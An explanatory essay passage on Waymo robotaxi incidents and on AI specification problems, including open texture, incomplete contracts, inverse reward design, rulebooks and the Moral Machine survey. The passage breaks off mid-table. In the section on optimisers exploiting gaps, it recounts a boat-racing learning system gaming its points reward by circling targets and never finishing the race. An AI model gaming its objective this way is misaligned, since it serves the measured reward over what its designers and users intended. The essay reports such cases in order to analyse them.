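The first cause could arise because a closed lane is often the emptiest on the road. A planner that gives a lot of weight to keeping clear of other vehicles will rate that lane highly unless it gives more weight to the closure. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that the car "sped up" with construction signs, lights and police in the distance.

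The software recall that followed covered 3,871 vehicles. The update made the cars better at recognizing work zones, ranked these zones above other hazards and slowed a car whenever it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered a work zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June.

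By the autumn, the cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites the new recall documents, which list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The three cars near Burlingame drove into their construction zone on 5 November. The freeway ban that California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed on 11 November covers driverless testing as well as rides. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department complained that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the ones in May.

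Waymo responded by suspending freeway rides for customers everywhere, but it kept testing with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 19 November, it filed a second freeway recall but had no software remedy ready. Waymo was still keeping its robotaxis off freeways on 30 November, according to Rivers. California's order lasts until Waymo shows the department that its corrections work.

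The autumn incidents were rare and injured nobody. At half a million trips a week, 11 incidents in 40 days is about one per 260,000 trips, though only some of those trips used freeways. But the incidents clustered, with five cars in one city on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Because the cars share their software, several in a row can misread the same set of cones, and construction workers then have to deal with each one.

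### Police officers in the road

An officer directing traffic by hand overrides the traffic lights and signs at an intersection, and a driver the officer has stopped should wait until waved on. Waymo's cars could follow hand signals, but on 8 May 2026 one of them stopped obeying a signal when it could no longer detect the person who had given it.

The fullest description is in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the recall filing on the car enthusiasts' website AutoSpies. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car had followed an officer's directions and that something then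 temporarily blocked the officer from view.

Waymo began updating the software in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November, together with the second freeway recall. Each recall appears to cover Waymo's whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It is too early to know how well the update works.

On 6 November, the day Waymo completed that update, one of its cars encountered a less obvious form of police traffic control, a California Highway Patrol "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan describes the practice in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*: patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass and the road ahead empties. The Waymo car tried to overtake them, briefly using the shoulder, before the police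 blocked it.

Hogan didn't know what a traffic break was when he first encountered one, and it confused him. He still slowed down and stayed behind because the officers clearly didn't want anyone to pass them. A driver who doesn't know the rule can get this right by asking what the police are probably trying to do. The car's behaviour doesn't show whether the software failed to identify the patrol cars or identified them and treated them as slow traffic.

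### How much to slow down

In two other cases, the car detected the hazard and slowed down, and the dispute is about whether it slowed enough. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and that the car continued at reduced speed. The software could respond this way to flooded lanes on faster roads generally. Driving into deep water can cause a loss of control, but stopping dead on a fast road is also dangerous, which may be why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it.

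Waymo's interim remedy left the driving software unchanged and used weather controls and map changes to keep 3,791 vehicles away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. These restrictions narrowed the cars' operational design domain but weren't enough everywhere. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

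In the other case, the only one in which a child was hurt, a Waymo car hit a girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. She had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and her injuries were minor. Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14.

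If the model is right, the car reacted very well once the girl appeared. But the comparison assumes "the same situation", which presumably includes the speed of 17 miles per hour. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, so a cautious driver might already have been going more slowly. Blad reports that NHTSA is also investigating the period before the girl appeared, including how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off time and whether they keep to posted limits. Whether 17 miles per hour was too fast depends partly on what people expect of a driver outside a school, which braking data don't measure.

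### Robots on the pavement

The public record on delivery robots is much thinner than the one on robotaxis. NHTSA's recall reports and defect investigations cover motor vehicles, so there is no equivalent series for machines that travel on pavements. How much the public learns about an incident usually depends on whether a bystander filmed it.

In September 2025, a video of a collision between a delivery robot and a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California, circulated widely. Anyone designing a pavement robot knows that it should keep out of people's way, especially when they can't easily step around it. But the video shows only how the robot moved, not why, and each possible cause would need a different fix. The robot might have failed to detect the scooter, predicted its path wrongly, or stopped as a precaution in the scooter's way. A remote operator might also have been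 steering it.

Waymo's school bus violations also looked alike on the buses' cameras. The conflict between two rules emerged only from the company's own analysis, and the remote agent's mistake only from a federal investigation. Without similar records for pavement robots, and a count of their trips and near misses, nobody outside the companies can say how often the robots break rules their designers knew, or why.

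### Which failures a better specification would have prevented

The incidents involve four kinds of failure. In a perception failure, the software doesn't recognise what is in front of it. In a failure of rule priority, it recognises the scene but gives priority to the wrong rule. In a memory failure, it loses an instruction that still applies. In a failure of human fallback, the car requests help from a person, who responds incorrectly.

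| Incident | Kind of failure | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Rule priority | Waymo's account in the recall report |
| School bus in Austin, 12 January 2026 | Human fallback, after the software was unsure | NTSB, preliminary |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | Perception | Waymo's account in the recall report |
| Flooded road, 20 April 2026 | Rule priority (driving on won over stopping) | Inferred from the recall report |
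| Officer's hand signal, 8 May 2026 | Memory of an instruction | Press accounts of the recall |
| Work zone in the Bay Area, 18 May 2026 | Rule priority, perception or both | Waymo's account in the recall report |
| Traffic break, 6 November 2026 | Unclear: perception or rule priority | Video and press accounts |
| Mobility scooter in West Hollywood, September 2025 | Unknown | Video only |

The Santa Monica collision doesn't belong in the table, because it isn't clear that the car broke any rule.

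A better specification would help most with deciding which rule takes priority. Anyone at Waymo would have known immediately whether a car should stay stopped for children or clear the way for their bus, but apparently nobody had made the software follow that answer in every case. Engineers could search for such conflicts systematically by comparing the rules in pairs and deciding which should take priority. Twenty rules make 190 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so this would be tedious but possible. But the answer can depend on the circumstances, and a third rule can complicate it.

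The hand-signal crash also looks preventable on paper. Compare two versions of the rule:

- Stop while an officer is signalling you to stop.
- Stop if the last signal you received from an officer was to stop.

If a truck hides the officer, a car following the first version may move, while a car following the second stays where it is. For the second version, the designers would have to specify what cancels the instruction, such as a wave to proceed, clear evidence that the officer has left, or confirmation from remote staff. Otherwise, the car would keep waiting after the officer had left.

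That last option relies on remote staff being right, which they weren't on 12 January. A specification can't stop people making mistakes, but it can require more certainty before a car acts on what they say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing a school bus with its signals on is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly behind one with its signals off. If *p* is the probability that the signals are on, the car should go only if

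1,000 × *p* < 1 − *p*

which means that *p* has to be below about 0.1%. Now suppose the software starts out undecided, at 50%, and remote agents give the wrong answer 1% of the time. After one "No", *p* is still 1%, ten times too high. After a second "No" from an independent agent, it falls to about 0.01%, and the car may go.

The figure assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, but two agents looking at the same blurred picture will tend to make the same mistake, so the real figure would be higher. A simpler rule would keep the car where it is until the bus moves or the car's own cameras show that the bus's signals are off, whatever the agent says. In the East Oltorf Street incident, this rule would have made an empty car wait briefly. Applied everywhere, it would leave some cars stuck behind parked buses.

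Perception failures are the hardest to prevent this way. The Phoenix cars needed to recognise a closure sign, and a rule about closed ramps doesn't help a car that hasn't recognised that the ramp is closed. A specification can still include rules for uncertain situations, as the June update did by slowing a car that might be in a work zone. Such rules reduce the harm from a mistake, but they work only if the software detects that it is uncertain, and the incidents in October and November suggest that the update was not enough.

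A company can also keep its cars out of the situation while it works out what went wrong, which doesn't require agreement about the cause. Waymo did this with freeways, which made trips slower for its passengers. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to take the same precaution and stop operating during the hours the district's buses were running, but Waymo refused.

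## Why rules and objectives stay incomplete, and how ranked rules help

Once Waymo's engineers had found the faulty order between two rules, they could correct it. They might hope to carry on like this, adding rules and reordering them, until the specification covered everything. An argument drawn from philosophy, economics and computer science holds that they would never finish. It has three premises:

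- General words such as "vehicle" and "clear" have unsettled borders, so no definition settles every case.
- Designers cannot list every situation a machine will meet.
- A machine that optimises an incomplete objective will ignore whatever the objective leaves out, or even exploit the gap.

If they all hold, any finite specification will eventually give a car a bad answer or none. But they aren't equally strong, and the conclusion would matter much less if a car could stop whenever its specification didn't cover the situation.

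### Words with unsettled borders

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked whether a cat that grew to a gigantic size would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. The ordinary meaning of "cat" doesn't settle the question, because nobody who used the word had such an animal in mind. Waismann called this feature of words "open texture". Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, mentions two more of his examples, a friend who disappears and radioactive gold. According to Margalit's summary in *Open Texture*, Waismann argued that no set of rules can fix how such a word applies in all possible situations, because we can't envisage them all.

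The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers a car, but whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car is much less clear. A delivery robot would be a new unclear case, since it has wheels and a motor but moves at walking pace and carries no passengers.

Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness, which an engineer can fix with a number. A company could define the "clear" road in the Highway Code's rule on solid lines as one with "no oncoming road user within 100 metres". That makes the distance exact but leaves open whether a riderless horse is a road user. An engineer could add horses to the definition, but other unforeseen cases would remain.

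Ogleznev (2023), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, argues that this is more than a problem of foresight, because the obstacle to a complete definition also lies within the concept itself. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge, and that he seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries.

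The objection about boundaries matters for cars because their software often draws boundaries without a definition. A network trained to label pedestrians has no definition of "pedestrian", yet it returns an answer for every image, including images of things its trainers never thought of. When the boundary is unsettled, the car still gets an answer, but nobody can guarantee beforehand that it will match what people would say about the case, and people may disagree.

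Open texture is a good reason to expect occasional surprises, but solving it completely would not have prevented most of the recent robotaxi failures. Everyone agreed that the bus in Austin was a school bus and that the freeway lanes in the Bay Area were closed.

### Why contracts and objectives leave things out

Economists have long studied a similar problem with contracts. A complete contract would state what a worker receives for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people can rarely write one. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

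They match the reasons contracts are incomplete with reasons designers give machines the wrong rewards. The examples in the last column apply their comparison to driving.

| Why a contract is incomplete | Counterpart in a machine's design | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Designers overlook something | Electric scooters, before they appeared in cities |
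| Drafting more terms costs too much | Engineering more cases costs too much | The million-odd combinations of 20 conditions |
| A court couldn't verify the term | Engineers don't know how to implement the reward | Courtesy to other drivers |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | Software updates |
| A third party will fill the gap in a dispute | A third party will fill the gap | Remote staff who answer a car's question |

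The last two rows describe gaps that people leave deliberately because they expect to know more later. An incomplete specification can therefore be sensible, provided that someone comes back to complete it.

Designers almost certainly can't list every situation, but that alone doesn't make their rules incomplete, because a rule can cover situations nobody listed. "Stay out of closed lanes" applies to every closed lane. But general rules like this depend on general words, and it isn't always clear what counts as "closed". Designers who try to avoid long lists end up relying on such open-textured words, and if they try to define the words precisely, they are soon writing lists again.

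People often manage with incomplete instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room, under a contract that doesn't mention vases. If a vase appears on the usual path, the worker walks around it, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job, or feeling ashamed. Law and custom add an implied term about vases to the contract. A robot with a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breakage would stay on the path and hit the vase.

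An extra rule telling the robot to disturb as little as possible wouldn't replace this background. If the boxes contained medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase, unless it was sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the machine's reward. Research on robots that learn norms aims to do this.

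### What an optimiser does with a gap

The standard example of a machine exploiting a gap in its objective is a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points, expecting it to win races. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount that the system learned to score highly by spinning in circles around the targets and never finished the course. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) traces such results to designers formalising "perform task X" when they mean something closer to performing it within the limits of common sense.

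The same thing can happen on a small scale in a car. Suppose a motion planner adds up penalties for long paths, jerky motion, low clearance and broken traffic rules, but has no penalty for soaking people. If driving through a puddle beside a bus stop gets 10.0 penalty points and steering round it gets 10.1 (the numbers are invented), the planner will drive through and soak the people waiting. It would do the same if the difference were only a hundredth of a point.

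Anything designers leave out of an objective has no effect on an optimiser's score, so the optimiser doesn't take it into account. To exploit a gap, though, the machine also has to find a loophole. The boat-racing system could try almost anything the game allowed. A car's planner usually compares a limited set of paths over the next few seconds, so it has fewer chances to find something perverse. A car that learned from recordings might steer round the puddle because the recorded drivers did, although nobody had set a penalty for splashing. The premise is therefore strongest for machines with an explicit objective and a lot of freedom to search, and weaker for machines that imitate people.

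Engineers can add a penalty for splashing once somebody complains, but some things are hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that it may be fairly easy to reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but difficult to reward it for accommodating other drivers. They draw on research about pay. Teachers paid according to test scores may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can produce better teaching. Similarly, a deliberately weak reward for speed might make a car more considerate.

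### Good coverage and a safe stop

An engineer could accept all this and still argue that a car doesn't need a complete specification, since human drivers don't have one. The specification would only need to cover the situations that make up nearly all driving and have the car stop safely in the rest.

The engineer is right that completeness is the wrong standard. A car with known gaps can still injure fewer people than human drivers do, as Waymo's crash record suggests. The plan to stop in all other cases is weaker, because stopping can also do harm, even on slow roads. A car that stops in a narrow street may block an ambulance. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) warns that a vehicle that stops whenever it is uncertain could become a traffic hazard. One of the 18 specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed noted that a car that put zero risk first might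 never move, and another said that unnecessary stops disrupt traffic and frustrate other drivers. These are informed opinions, though, and don't measure how much harm stopping does.

Even rare stops add up in a large fleet. Suppose a service giving half a million rides a week has one unnecessary stop per 1,000 rides, and each stop blocks a lane for five minutes. That makes 500 stops and about 42 hours of blocked lanes every week. The figures are invented, but they show why a fallback that seems harmless for one car needs as much thought as the behaviour it replaces.

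A car also has to detect that it needs the fallback, and the cars that missed the ramp-closure signs in Phoenix may not have done so. A better design would help the machine detect where its objective stops being reliable. It would also specify which rule to break when the machine can't follow them all.

### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to help with detection. The robot in the paper treats its stated objective as evidence about what its designer wanted, rather than as a definitive statement of it.

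In their example, an engineer called Alice is building a robot to travel to a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she rewards it for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She never thinks about lava, so she doesn't design the objective to handle it, and a robot that follows the objective literally may drive straight into the lava.

Alice did test her objective, but only on maps without lava. The robot can reason that an objective with a huge penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour on those maps, so Alice's choice reveals nothing about what she thinks of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this with a probability:

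P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*)

Here *V* is how well, by the standard of the true objective, a robot would do on the training maps if it followed the stated one. The number *β* describes how good a designer Alice is assumed to be. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards:

P(true objective | stated objective) ∝ P(stated objective | true objective) × P(true objective)

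As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot starts by assigning equal probability to three possible values for a square of lava: −10, 0 and +10. No path on the training maps touches lava, so *V* is the same for all three, and they stay equally likely. The robot is then given a map on which the direct route crosses two squares of lava and is otherwise worth 10 points, while a detour on dirt is worth 8.

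| True value of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | 8 |
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| +10 | 30 | 8 |
| Average | 10 | 8 |
| Worst case | −10 | 8 |

A robot that judges routes by their average outcome still drives through the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Uncertainty protects the robot only if it also plans cautiously, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had theirs choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour.

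They tested the method in a simple simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed its objective literally, even when it had no lava detector and worked from raw sensor readings. The task became much harder when Alice's objective depended on software that first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the software could label lava as the target. This result is the most relevant to driverless cars, which rely heavily on software that sorts what they see.

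The method can make a robot too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In the example above, if the unfamiliar squares had been worth +10 each, the robot would have scored 22 points less by taking the detour. Such caution only lengthens the route on an open field, but a narrow street may offer no other route, so a car that avoided every unfamiliar surface would have to stop, with the problems that stopping brings.

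The test also used a tiny world, simple objectives and an invented designer, so it shows that the inference can work, but not that it would work on a road. Its developers expected the next advance to come from having the robot ask its designer about doubtful cases. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead used their comparison to contracts to look beyond one designer's intentions to the norms of a community. This matters for value change, because a robot that works out perfectly what Alice meant in 2017 has not learned how her values changed afterwards.

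### Ranking rules behind a parked van

Even when a self-driving car interprets its situation correctly, it sometimes cannot obey every rule. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a way to specify which rules it should break. They developed it for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, part of Aptiv.

Each rule in a rulebook is a formula that gives every possible outcome a violation score. Zero means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues prefer to count the time spent above the limit, or to multiply that time by the size of the excess. If the score were simply 0 for staying below the limit and 1 for exceeding it, a car that had to exceed the limit briefly would have no reason to slow down again. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the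 energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can.

The rulebook then ranks the rules by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better. No number of minor violations can outweigh a major one, as they could if weighted penalties were added up. Unlike a hard constraint, the ranking always leaves the car a least bad option, even when every option breaks a rule.

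The blocked lane is an example from Censi and colleagues. Suppose for now that there is no cyclist and that the lane is just wide enough for the car to pass the van without crossing the line. Four rules apply: don't stay blocked, keep in the lane, leave enough clearance, and take a short path. Censi and colleagues score the first three as 0 or 1 to keep the example simple.

| Manoeuvre | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
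|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longer |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

(Waiting scores 1 on clearance because the car in the example pulls up close to the obstacle.)

If avoiding blockage ranks first, followed by lane keeping, clearance and path length, the car does not wait, because waiting is the only manoeuvre that would leave it blocked. Lane keeping ranks next, so the car squeezes past within its lane rather than crossing the line. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the car crosses the line instead. Censi and colleagues ran both rankings in nuTonomy's planner, and the planned paths differed in this way.

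A different order can also make the car wait. Suppose blockage ranks below both lane keeping and clearance, and the car stops far enough from the van that waiting scores 0 on clearance. Waiting then breaks neither of the higher-ranked rules, so the car waits for as long as the van stays there.

The cyclist's presence adds a rule against endangering people, which belongs above all the others. With clearance ranked over lane keeping, the best plan is to let the cyclist go by and then cross the line. The ranking applies only to plans the planner considers, so the planner must look far enough ahead to find this one. Otherwise its options are to wait indefinitely, cross in front of the cyclist or squeeze past, and under the same ranking it would squeeze past.

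### When the order is missing or wrong

Designers may leave two rules unranked relative to each other, such as lane keeping and clearance, while ranking both below blockage. Squeezing past an obstacle and crossing the lane line are then both better than waiting, but neither is better than the other. Squeezing past does worse on clearance, crossing does worse on lane keeping, and no higher rule makes up for either shortfall. Path length can't break the tie because it ranks below both rules.

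Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage. A shared rulebook can fix the priorities that matter to everyone, and each manufacturer can then add its own until the planner has a full order. This is reasonable if people would accept either manoeuvre. But if cyclists or delivery drivers care a lot about clearance, an engineer will have decided for them, perhaps without realising it.

A complete ranking can also be wrong. In another test, the planner was given false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the other lane, where it had more distance to brake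 and would hit the vehicle at a lower speed. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that were the car's fault than to avoiding those that others caused, the car stayed in its lane. The impact there would be faster, but the other vehicle would be at fault because it was travelling against the traffic.

The software worked correctly both times. A company's lawyers might prefer the ranking that avoids blame, while the people in both vehicles would probably prefer the slower crash. Censi and colleagues say that engineers shouldn't make such choices, and that regulation should set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate. Less dramatic ranking errors matter too. For example, Waymo's software may have ranked other freeway hazards above a closed lane.

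Another weakness of strict ranking is that it allows no compromise between ranks. Suppose clearance ranks above lane keeping and the required gap is 1.5 metres. A path that leaves 1.49 metres and stays in the lane will rank below one that leaves 1.5 metres and puts the whole car across the line. Designers can soften this by giving two rules the same rank and combining their scores with weights, but they then have to choose the weights, which is the same difficulty they faced with cost functions.

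Rulebooks can be manageable in size. nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups. Comparing every pair of 12 groups takes 66 comparisons, while comparing every pair of 200 rules takes 19,900. The rules within each group would still need some order, and even a complete set of rules would not list every situation in which they apply.

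A rulebook also makes some changes much safer than others. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the bottom, or ranking two previously unranked rules, never reverses a preference the rulebook already had between outcomes, but adding a rule higher up can. This helps engineers adapt a general rulebook to local law, but it helps less when values change. If the public comes to care much more about something, a new rule has to go near the top, or two old rules have to swap places. Engineers would then need to recheck decisions they thought they had settled.

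### When experts would break a rule

A ranking puts lawfulness either above or below something else, but specialists don't reason quite so neatly. Suryana and colleagues contacted 35 specialists and interviewed 18, all but one of whom worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. The interviews began with open questions about what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, efficiency, comfort, fairness and regulatory compliance.

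The experts then watched the video of the cyclist and the double yellow lines, predicted what would happen next and explained why. Those who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Several who expected it to overtake thought an impatient human would take the controls, which isn't possible in a robotaxi.

Some experts also volunteered an opinion about what the car should do. Only one said explicitly that it should stay behind the cyclist, and that expert was the only specialist in the legal aspects of automated vehicles. At least six thought it should overtake, arguing that following closely for a long time could distress the cyclist, frustrate passengers and hold up traffic. One expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind, while another cited it as a reason to overtake.

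From these answers, Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines:

- The car must always put safety first.
- Where strict obedience to the law would get in the way of legitimate values such as comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, the car should do the practical thing, provided that safety is fully maintained.
- Obeying the law remains the default, and carefully limited departures may be justified when obedience conflicts with a more important value.

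What the guidelines permit depends almost entirely on how strictly "fully maintained" is read. Crossing into the opposite lane almost always adds some risk, and no safe passing zone is visible in the video, according to its description. A literal reading would therefore rule out the manoeuvre that most of these experts favoured, while a looser one would allow some extra risk for comfort or speed and require somebody to decide how much. The guidelines also rest on opinions that the interviewers hadn't directly asked for. They are better evidence that a fixed ranking between law and convenience is too crude than of what the ranking should be.

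### Planning for conflicts between values

One response is to let the ranking depend on the situation. On AIhub, Rakow, Slavkovik and three other researchers propose conflict-sensitive design, in which designers look for situations where values or road users will conflict and use them to work out the car's priorities. In one of their examples, two automated cars approach a narrowing road from opposite ends, and each claims the right of way. The conflict may be real, or it may exist only because each car has misjudged what the other plans to do.

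The proposal extends the operational design domain to cover values. A "value-aligned" domain would also state which values take priority under which conditions, and when the car should pass a decision to someone else. Punctuality might rank above saving energy on the way to an important meeting, but below it on a leisure trip. Where neither value clearly comes first, the car could ask its passenger or the fleet's managers.

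This works for a choice between punctuality and energy, because a passenger has time to answer, but not for the researchers' opening example, in which a dog runs into the road and the car has a fraction of a second to brake, swerve or hit it. For cases like that, the designers have to foresee the conflict and settle the priorities beforehand. AIhub reports no test of the approach, so for now it is mainly a sensible question for designers to ask early.

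### Must a fixed specification go out of date?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a much stronger claim about foresight. He argues that any fixed encoding of human values, whether as rules, a reward or learned preferences, is insufficient to keep a capable and increasingly autonomous AI system aligned with those values. He combines three philosophical ideas:

- Facts about what people do can't establish what they ought to do. Recordings of drivers who pull round parked vans show only that they do it.
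- Human values are plural, and some have no common scale. If so, no set of weights for safety, liberty and fairness is the correct one.
- A system's own operation changes the world for which its designers encoded the values, so that the old concepts no longer fit.

Each problem has partial remedies, but Spizzirri argues that they undermine one another. Recording more behaviour doesn't help much if the people recorded hold conflicting values. Keeping several objectives separate avoids a false common scale, but the machine must still choose one action, and the meaning of the objectives may change while it operates. The rules for clearance and lane keeping are a small example of the difficulty, because the rulebook can leave them unranked but the car must favour one when they conflict.

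His examples of shifting concepts, such as "transparency" and "consent", concern AI assistants, but something similar could happen on a street. Suppose pedestrians learn that robotaxis always give way and start stepping out in front of them without looking. The designers wrote the rule "give way to pedestrians" for streets where people were wary of cars. The fleet itself would have made people less wary, and the same rule might then leave a robotaxi unable to move.

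The argument doesn't show that this will happen to every rule, or how soon or how badly. A rule to stay stopped while children board a school bus could remain acceptable for decades. Spizzirri acknowledges that he hasn't proved a fixed solution impossible, and says that fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools that do one task under outside monitoring. A robotaxi partly fits that description. It only drives, and its company and regulators monitor it, but it operates without a driver among people who never chose to deal with it.

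Spizzirri is also too dismissive of ordinary updates, at least for vehicles. He says that current retraining replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". When the Welsh speed limit fell from 30 to 20, a car needed only a fresher snapshot. He allows that frequent updates can keep the gap between a specification and people's values tolerable, so for cars a lot depends on how fast each of the two changes. Waymo took six months to finish updating its cars after one of them lost track of a police officer's signal, even though everyone agreed about what the car should have done. A norm that shifts over several years leaves enough time for an update, but only if somebody notices the shift.

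## Asking the public about crash dilemmas, and whether people answer the same way twice

Asking people is the obvious way to find out what they want from a driverless car, and asking again later can show whether their views have shifted. Censi and colleagues wanted an informed public debate to settle a car's priorities. Other researchers have proposed the more direct method of collecting millions of moral judgements from the public and using software to turn them into decisions wherever the specification has a gap. This could work only if the questions resemble choices that a car really makes and people would give much the same answers a week later.

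### Forty million answers

The best-known questions come from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) replaced the tram with a driverless car whose brakes have failed. Visitors to its website, which opened in June 2016, saw pictures of two outcomes, clicked on the one they preferred and moved on to the next dilemma. In one example, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it.

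Each session had 13 dilemmas, one of which was completely random. The other 12 dealt with the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number, with two dilemmas for each. The software also randomly varied which group would survive if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues could then estimate how much each of these nine factors mattered on average across all the others.

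"The Moral Machine Experiment" collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. For each factor, the strength of preference was measured as the difference between the probability of sparing characters with a given feature and the probability of sparing characters with the opposite one. For age, the difference was 0.49, which means that participants choosing between a younger and an older group spared the younger one about three times in four (0.745 minus 0.255 is 0.49). The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants cared much less about whether the car swerved, or whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians.

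Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and its respondents had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some territories under French influence, and its respondents had a much stronger preference for sparing the young. They also strongly favoured women and fit people, and were less inclined than the others to put humans ahead of pets. Some differences were related to economic conditions. For example, respondents in countries with more inequality favoured high-status characters over low-status ones more strongly.

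The respondents found the website and chose to play, so they weren't selected to represent their countries. PBS noted that the study's map shows no participants across huge parts of Africa, South America, Asia and the Middle East. Collecting forty million decisions makes the random error tiny but doesn't reduce this kind of bias. Among the 492,921 visitors who filled in a survey about themselves, no split by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences. A more representative sample might therefore change the strength of the main preferences more than their direction, although the survey covers only people who visited the site. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers shouldn't treat the data as the final word on what a society prefers.

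### From answers to a vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used an earlier batch of the same data to build a working decision procedure. It has four steps:

- Collect choices between pairs of outcomes from many people.
- Fit a model of each person's preferences.
- Combine all the models into one.
- When a car faces a dilemma, use the combined model to pick the outcome that the voters would choose.

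The third step happens in advance because a car in an emergency has no time to run a million models. Noothigattu and colleagues intend the procedure only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not resolve it.

Each voter's model is a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of girls or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Multiplying the features by the weights and adding up gives the outcome a score. The probability that the voter prefers outcome *X* to outcome *Z* is

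P(*X* over *Z*) = Φ(score of *X* − score of *Z*)

where Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a difference of 1 into about 84%. The computer chooses the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely. The combined model is simply the average of everyone's weights.

Here is a vote among three people, with invented weights, on whether to save two adults or one child.

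| Voter | Weight per adult | Weight per child | Score for two adults | Score for one child | More likely to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
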